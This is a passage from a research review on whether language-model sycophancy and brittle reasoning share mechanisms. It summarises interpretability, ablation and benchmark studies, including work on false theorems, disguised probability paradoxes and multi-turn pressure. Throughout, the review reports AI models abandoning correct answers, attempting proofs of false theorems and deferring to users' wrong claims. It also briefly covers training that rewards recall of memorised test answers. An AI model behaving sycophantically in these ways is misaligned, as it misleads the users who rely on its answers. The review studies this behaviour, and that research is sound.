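Chen and colleagues left out mathematics and formal logic because multi-step computation probably relies on different mechanisms from factual recall. This excludes the problems where brittle reasoning mostly appears. Vennemeyer and colleagues included arithmetic, but only simple problems such as 18 − 12. The accounts of what individual attention heads do also come mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models still give way to users,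 but outside researchers can't patch their activations to check whether the mechanism is the same.

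## Whether sycophancy shares machinery with other kinds of cue-following

A user's opinion is only one of the cues that can lead a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise give. If an irrelevant fact or a misleading pattern affects the answer through the same components as a user's opinion, sycophantic agreement is one case of a wider weakness, and it becomes more plausible that sycophancy and brittle reasoning share machinery. Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B seem to conflict on this point. Gupta and colleagues found a separate direction for each cue, while Shapira and colleagues, in their paper on in-context updating, found that deference to users shares weights with the general ability to revise an answer.

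### Seven cues and their directions

Gupta and colleagues study seven cues. Four are a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, a false record of the model's own earlier answer, and an argument for a wrong option. The other three are sets of worked examples placed before the question. One set has wrong labels, and two contain a planted pattern, such as the squares from Chua and colleagues' benchmark. The squares are the closest of the seven to a learned shortcut, because the model has to pick up a spurious correlation.

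For each cue, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own. They separated the ones on which it switched to the cue's answer from the ones on which it kept the right answer. The direction is

d = (μ_switched − μ_kept) / ‖μ_switched − μ_kept‖,

where each μ is an average of the activations at the prompt's last token, and the double bars give the length of the vector. If the averages were (3, 5) and (0, 1), the difference would be (3, 4), its length 5, and d would be (0.6, 0.8). For most cues, the researchers calculated one direction from each of four sets of questions and averaged them.

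To check that a direction wasn't specific to one question set, they built it from the other sets and used it to predict when the model would follow the cue in the set left out. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.69 for Mistral to 0.82 for Qwen. Predictions were better for the user's guess (0.76 to 0.88) than for the squares (0.61 to 0.75). In Llama, the signal was strongest at layer 17, where Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the model begins to retrieve its answer.

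Whether the cues resemble each other depends on the model. The table gives the cosines between pairs of directions.

| Pair of cues | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User's guess and irrelevant fact | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| User's guess and wrongly labelled examples | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| User's guess and squares | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant fact and wrongly labelled examples | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant fact and squares | 0.00 | 0.72 |
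| Wrongly labelled examples and squares | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| User's guess and false record of an earlier answer | −0.25 | 0.34 |

On Qwen, the first four cues in the table form a tight cluster, with cosines from 0.72 to 0.85. The same four cluster weakly on Gemma and Mistral and not significantly on Llama or OLMo. Gupta and colleagues identified the cluster from Qwen's results, so its strength there is partly due to selection, but that selection doesn't explain the lack of a significant cluster on Llama and OLMo.

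On Llama, the averaged directions for the squares and the user's guess have a cosine of only 0.04, and noise is not a good explanation for a value that low. The directions for the squares did agree poorly across question sets, with an average cosine of 0.22, compared with 0.62 for the user's guess. But if the two cues had the same true direction and the question sets differed only by independent noise, the averaged directions would still have a cosine of about 0.68.

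High cosines are harder to interpret. A model probably follows any cue more often when it is less sure of the answer. The difference between switched and kept answers would then partly reflect doubt about the question, and the directions for different cues would look alike even if separate components handled each cue. Gupta and colleagues controlled for this in base models by repeating the analysis on prompts without the cue, but that control doesn't cover the assistant versions, where the cluster appears.

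### What partial transfer shows

Steering tests for shared machinery more directly. Gupta and colleagues subtracted one cue's direction while the model was following another cue, then counted how many of the lost answers the model recovered.

| Direction subtracted | Answers recovered, Llama | Answers recovered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
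| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Most of the effect transferred between cues. Another cue's direction produced 74% as much recovery as the cue's own direction on Llama and 63% as much on Qwen, counting only recovery beyond what a random direction produced. Based on the cosines, one would expect less transfer on Llama than on Qwen, because Llama's directions are mostly unrelated.

Two directions with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect on a model's answer, because cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, while the answer may depend on only a few. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but if only the first coordinate affects the answer, subtracting either vector has the same effect.

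The role of the common part is less clear. The cues might enter through separate heads and meet only at the late heads that retrieve an answer. The steering acted on every layer, so it would reach those late heads whichever cue's direction the researchers used. But the late heads also retrieve right answers, so they would not be a shared shortcut.

Llama's results give some reason to suspect this. Among the steering strengths that preserved at least 90% of the answers the model had kept despite a cue, the best was 0.1, which recovered only 7.4% of the answers lost to the cue. The transfer test used a strength of 0.5, which recovered more lost answers, so it must have spoiled over 10% of the kept ones. On Qwen, the strength used in the transfer test preserved about 95% of the kept answers. Qwen's transfer, though smaller, is therefore better evidence that the cues share something specific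 to cue-following.

For each cue, Gupta and colleagues also built a pooled direction from all the other cues and compared it with the cue's own direction. The cue's own direction predicted better in every case on both models. So the cues share some causal parts, but no single direction for following cues accounts for all of them. Similar behaviour also does not reliably indicate similar machinery. A user's guess and a false record of the model's own answer both push the model toward an answer already in the text, yet on Llama their directions point slightly away from each other.

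In a pilot test with written reasoning instead of single-letter answers, the researchers found much weaker directions that were largely unrelated to the ones described here.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim while keeping the claim the same. They gave multiple-choice questions to two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet), kept the questions that a model answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

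The models followed false claims from every source tested, including the user, a friend and credible sources. An unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a friend, but credible sources had far more influence than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers given new information. On their account, the model gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

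They also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition, the models were told that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, they were told that only an independent grader would see it. In both, they were told that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in the two conditions. To check that the models understood the difference, the researchers added a game in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response.

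This is good evidence against approval-seeking that depends on who sees the answer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the behaviour originally came from rewarding approval, because preference training could have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the model would then keep doing so whoever saw the answer.

The model that resisted users more also resisted good evidence more. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the gap remained where the source was right and the model had been wrong. A model can therefore score well on a sycophancy test partly because it tends to keep its answers, even when they are wrong.

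The comparison between models could simply reflect how readily each changes its first answer. So Shapira and colleagues also changed one model at a time, using instructions that warned only about the user's claims and, in open models, steering. These measures made the models less responsive to credible sources as well as to the user's claims, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

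### Removing a thousand weights

To look for shared machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed weights that support deference to users from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then measured what else changed. They scored each weight w by

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the loss on a response in which the model gives way. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if w became zero. If w is 0.5 and the slope ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.2, the score is 0.1, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely.

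The researchers averaged this score over 512 examples of the model giving way. They did not change the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million, to zero.

Removing the chosen weights made the models give way less often on new questions with the original style of prompt. The rate fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The models also gave way less under styles of pressure that weren't used to choose the weights. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, Llama's rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Most general abilities changed little, though Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

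The models also lost useful corrections. The table shows how much each claim raised the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the answer it suggested. An increase of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 268, and an increase of 3.63 multiplies them by about 38.

| Claim added to the question | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
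| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |

In Llama, the repair did more harm than good by this measure. It cut the effect of a reliable correction by 53% and the effect of a user's false suggestion by 35%. In Qwen, the repair was somewhat selective, cutting the effect of a reliable correction by 25% and that of a false suggestion by 42%. The work on opinion heads tested only false opinions, so it left open whether the same machinery also responds to justified corrections. The Llama figures indicate that at least some of the machinery behind sycophantic agreement also lets the model accept a justified correction.

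Removing the weights barely changed how Llama responded to a user's doubt, even though doubt made up half of the examples used to choose them. This fits the earlier finding that Llama handles doubt and named answers largely through different heads. Removing the weights also had no consistent effect on praise for users' work or validation of their views.

Shapira and colleagues then chose a second set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions in the prompts. This set shared 38.8% of its weights with the first set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Two sets chosen at random would almost never share a single weight. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the sycophancy sets shared 84.7% of their weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, which gives a realistic upper limit. The overlap between the two behaviours is therefore a little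 under half the overlap between repeated selections for sycophancy.

The weights selected for factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%. But the recall questions were open-ended, while the other two selections used multiple-choice questions, so some of the overlap between those two could come from the format. The researchers limited this problem by protecting the weights most important for neutral multiple-choice questions.

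### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies compare different ranges of cues, so both can be right. Every cue in Shapira and colleagues' experiments is a statement for or against an answer, and only the speaker and the wording change. Gupta and colleagues compare such statements with planted patterns and false records. The same mechanism could weigh assertions from users, professors and textbooks without also handling patterns in worked examples.

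The methods also detect different parts of the process. Gupta and colleagues subtract one group of prompts from another, and both groups contain the cue. Suppose that registering a suggestion adds 5 to one coordinate whether or not the model then follows it. The subtraction cancels that 5, so the resulting direction doesn't include this step, even though the model couldn't follow the suggestion without it. Removing weights can reveal such a component.

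The two studies come closest to testing the same thing when they examine learning from examples. After Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that take in assertions, their models could still work out from a few examples what arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" meant. Llama's accuracy on one such task went from 90% to 88%, and Qwen's from 62% to 68%. Those weights therefore don't seem necessary for picking up a pattern. This fits Gupta and colleagues' result for Llama, where the directions for the user's guess and the squares are unrelated. It fits their result for Qwen less well, because the cosine between the two directions is 0.73. However, following the pattern helps in the label task, and a model might use different components when a pattern misleads it.

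The results support the idea that models use the same machinery to follow claims about the answer, whoever makes them. They give much less support to the idea that models also use this machinery to follow spurious patterns, which would have to be true for sycophancy to share machinery with shortcuts in general.

### A wider claim about compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, meaning that a model states something false as if it were true. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict it fairly well. When the researchers multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3, higher factors generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, give way to a user's doubts and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret the neurons as encoding a general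 tendency to comply.

Accepting a false premise is the closest of these to a reasoning failure. When Ishraq and colleagues gave small models contradictory mathematics problems, the models similarly proceeded without flagging the contradiction. But a question about a cat's feathers doesn't require a chain of steps, so the result provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning.

A later test weakens the claim. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination. But silencing them in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas silencing neurons that cause false answers should raise it. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the selected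 ones. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a close substitute among those left out, so the method doesn't identify a unique set. The paper did not repeat the tests of sycophancy or false premises.

Gao and colleagues also found that the neurons predict hallucination in base models, while Gupta and colleagues found only weak traces of most cues in base models. These findings are compatible because a model can state falsehoods without following a cue.

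### Cues in the prompt and shortcuts in the weights

All seven of Gupta and colleagues' cues are in the prompt, including the planted patterns, which the model first encounters in the worked examples. A reasoning shortcut such as "use every number" would come from training. A model could be good at ignoring cues in the prompt but bad at ignoring shortcuts from training, or the reverse.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) located a shortcut that relies on stored answers. Reinforcement learning can raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on some public mathematics tests even when the rewards are random or wrong, probably because the model saw those tests in pretraining and the extra training makes it recall the answers. Yan and colleagues studied problems that the model got wrong before this training and right after it. They traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20,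 and more to the feedforward parts of those layers, which process each token separately, than to the attention heads.

Restoring the original feedforward weights in those three layers lowered accuracy on such problems in one test from 98% to 86%. The model had scored 78% with all its original weights, so this removed 12 of the 20 points gained. On a newer test that the model had not memorised, accuracy stayed at 70%. Llama showed no sign of the mechanism, as we would expect if it had not memorised the tests.

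The location of recall is slight evidence against shared machinery. The work on opinion heads traced a user's answer through attention, which can retrieve information from elsewhere in the prompt. A memorised answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. But Yan and colleagues studied recall that gives the right answer. They did not alter the problems to test whether the same layers produce the memorised answer when it is no longer correct.

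Another line of work looks for a general mechanism that switches a model between reasoning and recall. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) subtracts average activations on factual questions, such as the capital of the USA, from those on questions that need reasoning, to find a direction that separates the two. A direction that separates two kinds of question may not distinguish a fresh solution from a remembered one to the same puzzle. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) also raises doubt about whether a direction found before training stays the same afterwards.

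### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

In the apple problem, the user's guess of 25 and the 5 small apples are both numbers in the prompt, so a component that makes models repeat what they have read could promote either. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes an effect called contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce a token that has appeared in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Turning off certain attention heads greatly weakened the effect and made the output resemble what the model would have written without the distracting text. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how far such heads work across different kinds of fact.

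Entrainment could plausibly contribute to both sycophancy and brittle reasoning, but like the opinion heads, it can't produce the wrong answer of 30 by itself, because the model must also select subtraction for the 5. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied how the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B selects operations. They found that the model drops the story's details by layer 22, selects the operations by layer 36, brings in the numbers at layer 40 and has the answer by layer 80.

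Researchers added an irrelevant but distracting clause to school word problems. Filler clauses that gave the same numbers in a neutral description distracted the model less. The model therefore can't only be following a rule to use every number, because the wording around the numbers also affects it.

For problems that the model solved with the filler but not with the distraction, Qu and Gomes copied the question's activations from the filler run into the distraction run. Copying them at any layer up to 22 fully undid the effect of the distracting clause. By layer 36, recovery had dropped to 0.10, where 1 is complete. The error therefore takes hold while the model is choosing its operations.

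The researchers then looked for attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that attended to the distracting clause. They found 163 that pushed the model towards using the number in that clause and 134 that pushed against it. Doubling the output of the 134 corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads. Doubling the output of the 163 also corrected 33%, so those heads can't simply be the cause of the error. Qu and Gomes warn that their score covers only one of the ways a head affects the answer.

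Removing these heads did far more harm than the distraction had. On ordinary problems that the model had always solved, accuracy fell to 6% without the 163 heads and to 2% without all 297. Two annotators who read a sample of the failures agreed that 91% involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% after the removal of random heads. But the random heads came from other layers, so the test doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than other heads in the same layers. The 297 are also about a third of all the heads in those layers.

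These heads normally plan a solution, and the distracting clause disrupts that planning, so removing them could not repair the model. Sycophantic agreement looks easier to separate from ordinary question answering in the smaller Llama model, where removing any one opinion head did little harm to accuracy on questions without an opinion. The comparison is loose, because that test removed one head at a time and the other removed hundreds from a much larger model. Qu and Gomes did not test sycophancy, and neither Gupta and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tested perturbed reasoning problems. No study yet appears to change one set of components and measure both failures.

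## Whether the two failures rise and fall together

If sycophancy and brittle reasoning share a cause, models prone to one should usually be prone to the other. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) measured both in the same models in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* They gave 70 probability problems to models from eight developers, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 16 configurations. Fifty problems were ordinary textbook exercises, and the other 20 were counterintuitive, meaning that a common rule of thumb leads to a wrong answer. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems.

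That gap could exist because the counterintuitive problems are harder. So the researchers also compared famous paradoxes with versions that had the same structure but told a different story. The models solved nearly all the famous versions, but their performance fell by over 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original, so performance may fall further on a truly unfamiliar version.

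### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

The Florence version replaces the goats with sheep and changes what the contestant wants. One of the sheep is a lost "golden sheep", and its owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The host can't tell the two sheep apart, so he opens one of the unchosen sheep doors at random. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Should she switch?

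| Behind the contestant's door | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, so the golden sheep is behind her door with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and she should stay. The solution in the companion problem collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), confirms this. Several models answered "switch".

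Those models probably remembered that switching wins the car two times out of three, which is still true. But the contestant now wants the golden sheep, and since the car is probably behind the other door, the golden sheep is probably behind hers. Solving the new version therefore takes the familiar logic and one small extra step. As with the trivialised puzzles, a model that only recalls the famous answer gets it wrong.

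### The same puzzles with a wrong suggestion

To measure sycophancy, Avena and colleagues added to each counterintuitive problem a note that began "My take" and gave the wrong answer a person would typically give. Accuracy fell by 11% on average when the note gave only the answer, by 7% when it also included a fallacious argument that the researchers had written, and by 34% when the argument came from a language model that had got the problem wrong.

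These changes are relative to a baseline of 0.59, so a fall of 34% is about 0.20, or four of the 20 problems, while a fall of 7% is less than one problem. The data therefore can't show that a bad argument works less well than no argument. The effect of the model-written arguments is much clearer. Each of these arguments came from the best-performing model that had failed the problem, so it probably contained a mistake that capable models easily make. Finding that mistake takes reasoning, so a model with no tendency to defer to users might still accept the argument.

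A user's wrong suggestion can also match the error the model might make on its own. If a user recommends switching in the golden-sheep problem and the model agrees, it may have followed the user, recalled the classic answer, or done both. The fall in accuracy measures the suggestion's average effect, but it doesn't separate the two influences on a given problem.

Two results count against a close link between the failures. First, resistance to suggestions correlated only weakly with baseline accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, did well without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to model-written arguments. Second, step-by-step reasoning generally helped with the counterintuitive problems but did not clearly protect against suggestions.

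The weak correlation is less informative than it looks. Avena and colleagues measured resistance by the number of points a model lost, and a model that scores 0.84 has more points to lose than one that scores 0.30. This could hide a real tendency for better reasoners to resist suggestions. The sample is also small. Even if the 16 configurations were independent, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. They come in closely related pairs, so the range is probably wider. Baseline accuracy on counterintuitive problems also isn't quite a measure of brittle reasoning. A closer test would compare how much accuracy each model loses when a problem is disguised with how much it loses when a suggestion is added.

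### False theorems that a model could or couldn't have caught

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) links sycophancy to difficulty using a much larger set of problems. The researchers altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 501 false but plausible theorems. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks the model to show that the difference is 40, which is wrong. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the false theorems, and the researchers counted how often eleven models tried to prove them.

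GPT-5 tried to prove false theorems least often, in 28.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, in 70.1%. For the 318 theorems based on proof problems, the researchers also checked whether each model could solve the original problem. The table gives the percentage of false theorems that some of the models tried to prove.

| Model | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47.2 |
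| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Grok-4 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6 | 83.3 |

Most models accepted false theorems considerably more often when they couldn't solve the original problem, though the difference was negligible for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4. Across all eleven models, the correlation between the share of original problems solved and the rate of sycophancy was −0.68. The main exception is DeepSeek-V3.1, which was the most sycophantic model despite being fairly good at the original problems. Without it, the correlation would be −0.88.

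DeepSeek-V3.1 could apparently detect many of the errors but usually didn't check for them. Its rate fell by about 34 points, to near that of the best models, when it was told to check the problem before solving it.

The failures on unsolved problems may not be sycophantic agreement, because sycophancy requires that the model would otherwise reject the claim. Petrov and colleagues argue that they are sycophancy because Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, tried to disprove the same theorems 97.7% of the time when asked to prove the opposite. But a model that cannot tell which statement is true could also follow both instructions. The result does show that the wording of the request largely determines which side the model argues for.

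BrokenMath's false theorems are also perturbed competition problems. A model that has memorized the original might miss the change, as it might with a disguised paradox, and the benchmark would count this as sycophancy. Some of the link between the two failures may therefore come from how researchers build the tests.

### When leaving out hard problems raises the rate

In BrokenMath, GPT-5 was less sycophantic on problems it could solve. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports the reverse for GPT-5.2 on self-contradictory synthetic mathematics problems. The model behaved sycophantically on 36.0% of all problems and on 70.2% of those within its competence.

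If the exclusion only removed problems from the count, the excluded ones must make up at least 49% of the total, because 0.360/0.702 is about 0.51. The model's rate on them must also be below 36%. This may be because a model has to get fairly far into a problem before it can go along with the contradiction. A model that gets lost may give up or produce an answer that doesn't count as sycophantic. In BrokenMath, by contrast, any attempt to prove the false theorem counts, however poor the proof.

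*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with users' hints. GPT-3.5 solved only 43% of 100 hard arithmetic word problems but followed none of the wrong hints on them. On easier problems, it followed 24% of wrong hints. A frontier model solved 76% of the hard problems but followed 8% of the wrong hints. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports the same comparison, identifies the frontier model as GPT-5.1, and finds the difference between 0% and 8% statistically significant.

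Chang's explanation is that a model needs some ability to construct a plausible argument for a wrong hint. This would fit the contradictory problems too. But copying the user's number takes no ability, so the explanation works only if GPT-3.5 would not give an answer it couldn't argue for. Whatever the reason, a sycophancy score that includes unsolvable problems can be either too high or too low.

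### Task, model and pressure

Those comparisons involve different problems, which may differ in more than difficulty. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied the task, the model and the type of pressure within one experiment. Eight models answered 200 questions with reasoning turned off. The user then pushed a particular answer for three turns, either just repeating it or adding one of 12 elements, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. The researchers graded 103,939 replies, including some from two of the models with reasoning at its maximum.

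They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a model would adopt the user's answer, then removed one factor at a time. They measured the fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than always using the average rate. The full regression scored 0.523. Removing the type of task lowered the score by 0.485, removing which language model was tested lowered it by 0.139, and removing the type of pressure lowered it by 0.009.

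The size of the task effect depends partly on which tasks the researchers included. The models gave up common facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's personal choices in 77.0%, and such a large difference will dominate any regression. A comparison within logic puzzles is more useful for studying shared causes. A puzzle might ask which pet the Dane owns, while the user insists that it is the dog. Ruling this out can take one clue or a combination of many. The researchers used a program to find the minimum number of clues needed and paired easy and hard questions about the same puzzle. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16.

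They then separated puzzles that a model could reliably solve from those it couldn't, based on its first answers in other conversations about the same puzzle. Models gave in on 3.5% of the hard questions they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those they couldn't. Only the 3.5% clearly meets the strict definition of sycophantic agreement. Most of what would be counted as sycophancy on these questions under a simple score happened when the model had no reliable answer to defend.

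This rate is much lower than the 21% to 57% that BrokenMath found on solved problems. In BrokenMath, the user asks the model to prove a false claim, whereas in the puzzle conversations the user only disputes an answer the model has already given to a neutral question. A request for a proof may lead a model to assume the statement is true, even if it would defend its own answer in an argument.

The finding that pressure barely matters also has limits. Every condition contained the same statement of the user's answer, and only the words before it changed. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) varied the challenge itself. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39% to 48% of its correct answers when the user said "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer," but only 13% to 18% under three milder challenges. So a direct assertion may matter more than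 the arguments or feelings that accompany it, at least for some models. Llama 3.1 8B, however, was most vulnerable to emotional appeals.

Pokharel and Agrawal also tested whether models resist pressure better in languages they know better, by asking the same questions in six languages. Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, where it answered 70% and 73% of two sets of questions correctly, but it abandoned 64% and 63% of those correct answers under pressure. In Japanese it answered 60% and 52% correctly and abandoned 10% and 25% of those answers. If weak ability caused most of Qwen's sycophancy, it should have abandoned a larger share of its correct answers in Japanese than in English. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, was the most accurate of the three models and gave up the fewest correct answers.

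Their way of counting shows how easily ability can distort a comparison. They sort each trial by whether the model's first answer is right and whether the model changes it under pressure. Abandoning a right answer counts as "true sycophancy", and abandoning a wrong one counts as "uninformed deference". True sycophancy made up 23% of Llama's trials on one set of questions and 28% of Qwen's on the other. But Llama had fewer right answers to abandon. As a share of right answers, its rate was 49% and Qwen's was 44%, which reverses the ranking.

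All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. They changed 64% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions. Changing a wrong answer isn't necessarily a fault, because a user who says the answer is wrong is correct.

### When more reasoning helps

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues also changed the models' ability directly by setting reasoning to its maximum. The share of hard puzzle questions solved rose from 24.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 69.9% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate of adopting the user's wrong answer fell to zero for both models, from 12.5% for Luna and 19.2% for Claude. Some of Claude's improvement comes from missing data, since its replies to some of the largest puzzles exceeded the length limit. In conversations that the researchers could compare in both settings, Claude's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell by 7.8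 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the Florence result that reasoning gave no clear protection. The Florence models reasoned at medium effort, and the most damaging suggestions came with a plausible argument. A model can reliably reject a wrong answer to a logic puzzle if it can work through every clue, but it may accept a wrong argument about a probability puzzle it can't quite solve, however long it reasons.

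Other studies also report mixed results. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models shifted under pressure about as much as comparable models without reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* studied models that interpret images and found no consistent relationship between the length of their reasoning and how often they gave in. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that the association between reasoning and keeping a correct answer differed across its three models, even after adjusting for the topic and other features of each question.

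Reasoning therefore seems to reduce both failures when it lets a model work out an answer it couldn't reach without it. That would happen even if the failures had separate causes, because a model with a reliable answer is harder to mislead by any means.

### Uncertainty can link failures with separate causes

A model can also be unsure of an answer that it usually gets right. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times. They expressed the spread of the answers as entropy:

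H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of attempts that give answer a. If a model gives one answer 90 times and another 10 times, H is about 0.47 bits. The researchers then suggested a different, wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it.

Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7.0% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way, and on 77.2% of the rest. The second figure is based on few questions, since the overall rate of 9.9% implies that the model was uncertain about only around 4% of them. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4 were 5.5% and 21.9%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, uncertainty made little difference on most question sets.

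Guo and colleagues conclude that current tests overestimate sycophancy because they include cases where the model is merely unsure. In their own data, though, leaving out the uncertain questions lowered the average rate by only two to three points on each of the four question sets. Nor does this remove every question that a model can't answer, because a model may, for example, give the same wrong answer to a difficult medical question 100 times.

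Guo and colleagues also compare the results with two explanations of human conformity. People may go along with others to avoid conflict (normative influence) or because others may know better (informational influence). Guo and colleagues attribute switching under certainty to normative influence and the increase under uncertainty to informational influence. They argue that if sycophancy from training were the whole explanation, a model's uncertainty shouldn't matter. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts an experiment from behavioural economics to separate the two influences in language models.

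A single learned habit can have a small effect on a confident answer and a large effect on an uncertain one, so the pattern doesn't require two kinds of conformity. For example, if training has taught a model to lower the log-odds of its own answer by 2 whenever a user disagrees, an answer with a probability of 99% falls to 93%, while one at 60% falls to 17%.

The example also shows why the same problems might produce both sycophancy and brittle reasoning. Suppose that a distracting clause also lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2, but acts through separate parts of the model. With either the user's guess or the distracting clause added, the model would usually get the 60% problem wrong and the 99% problem right. Across many problems, the two failures would be strongly correlated even though their mechanisms are unrelated.

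### Why a raw correlation between models misleads

General ability can create the same illusion when researchers compare models instead of problems. Suppose that, across many models, sycophancy and brittle reasoning have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.7 with general ability. These figures are invented, though BrokenMath's correlation of −0.68 suggests that −0.7 is realistic for sycophancy on difficult mathematics.

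A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things are related among cases with the same value of a third. If s is sycophancy, b is brittle reasoning and g is general ability, the formula is

r(s, b given g) = (r_sb − r_sg · r_bg) / √((1 − r_sg²)(1 − r_bg²)).

Here the product of the two correlations with ability is (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49, so ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between the failures. The partial correlation is

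(0.6 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

Controlling for ability removes most of the apparent link between the two failures. The remaining partial correlation of 0.22 may not be real, because no benchmark measures ability perfectly. If a fifth of the variance in the ability scores is random noise, each failure's correlation with true ability is about −0.78. The product of those two correlations is 0.61, which lowers the partial correlation to about −0.03.

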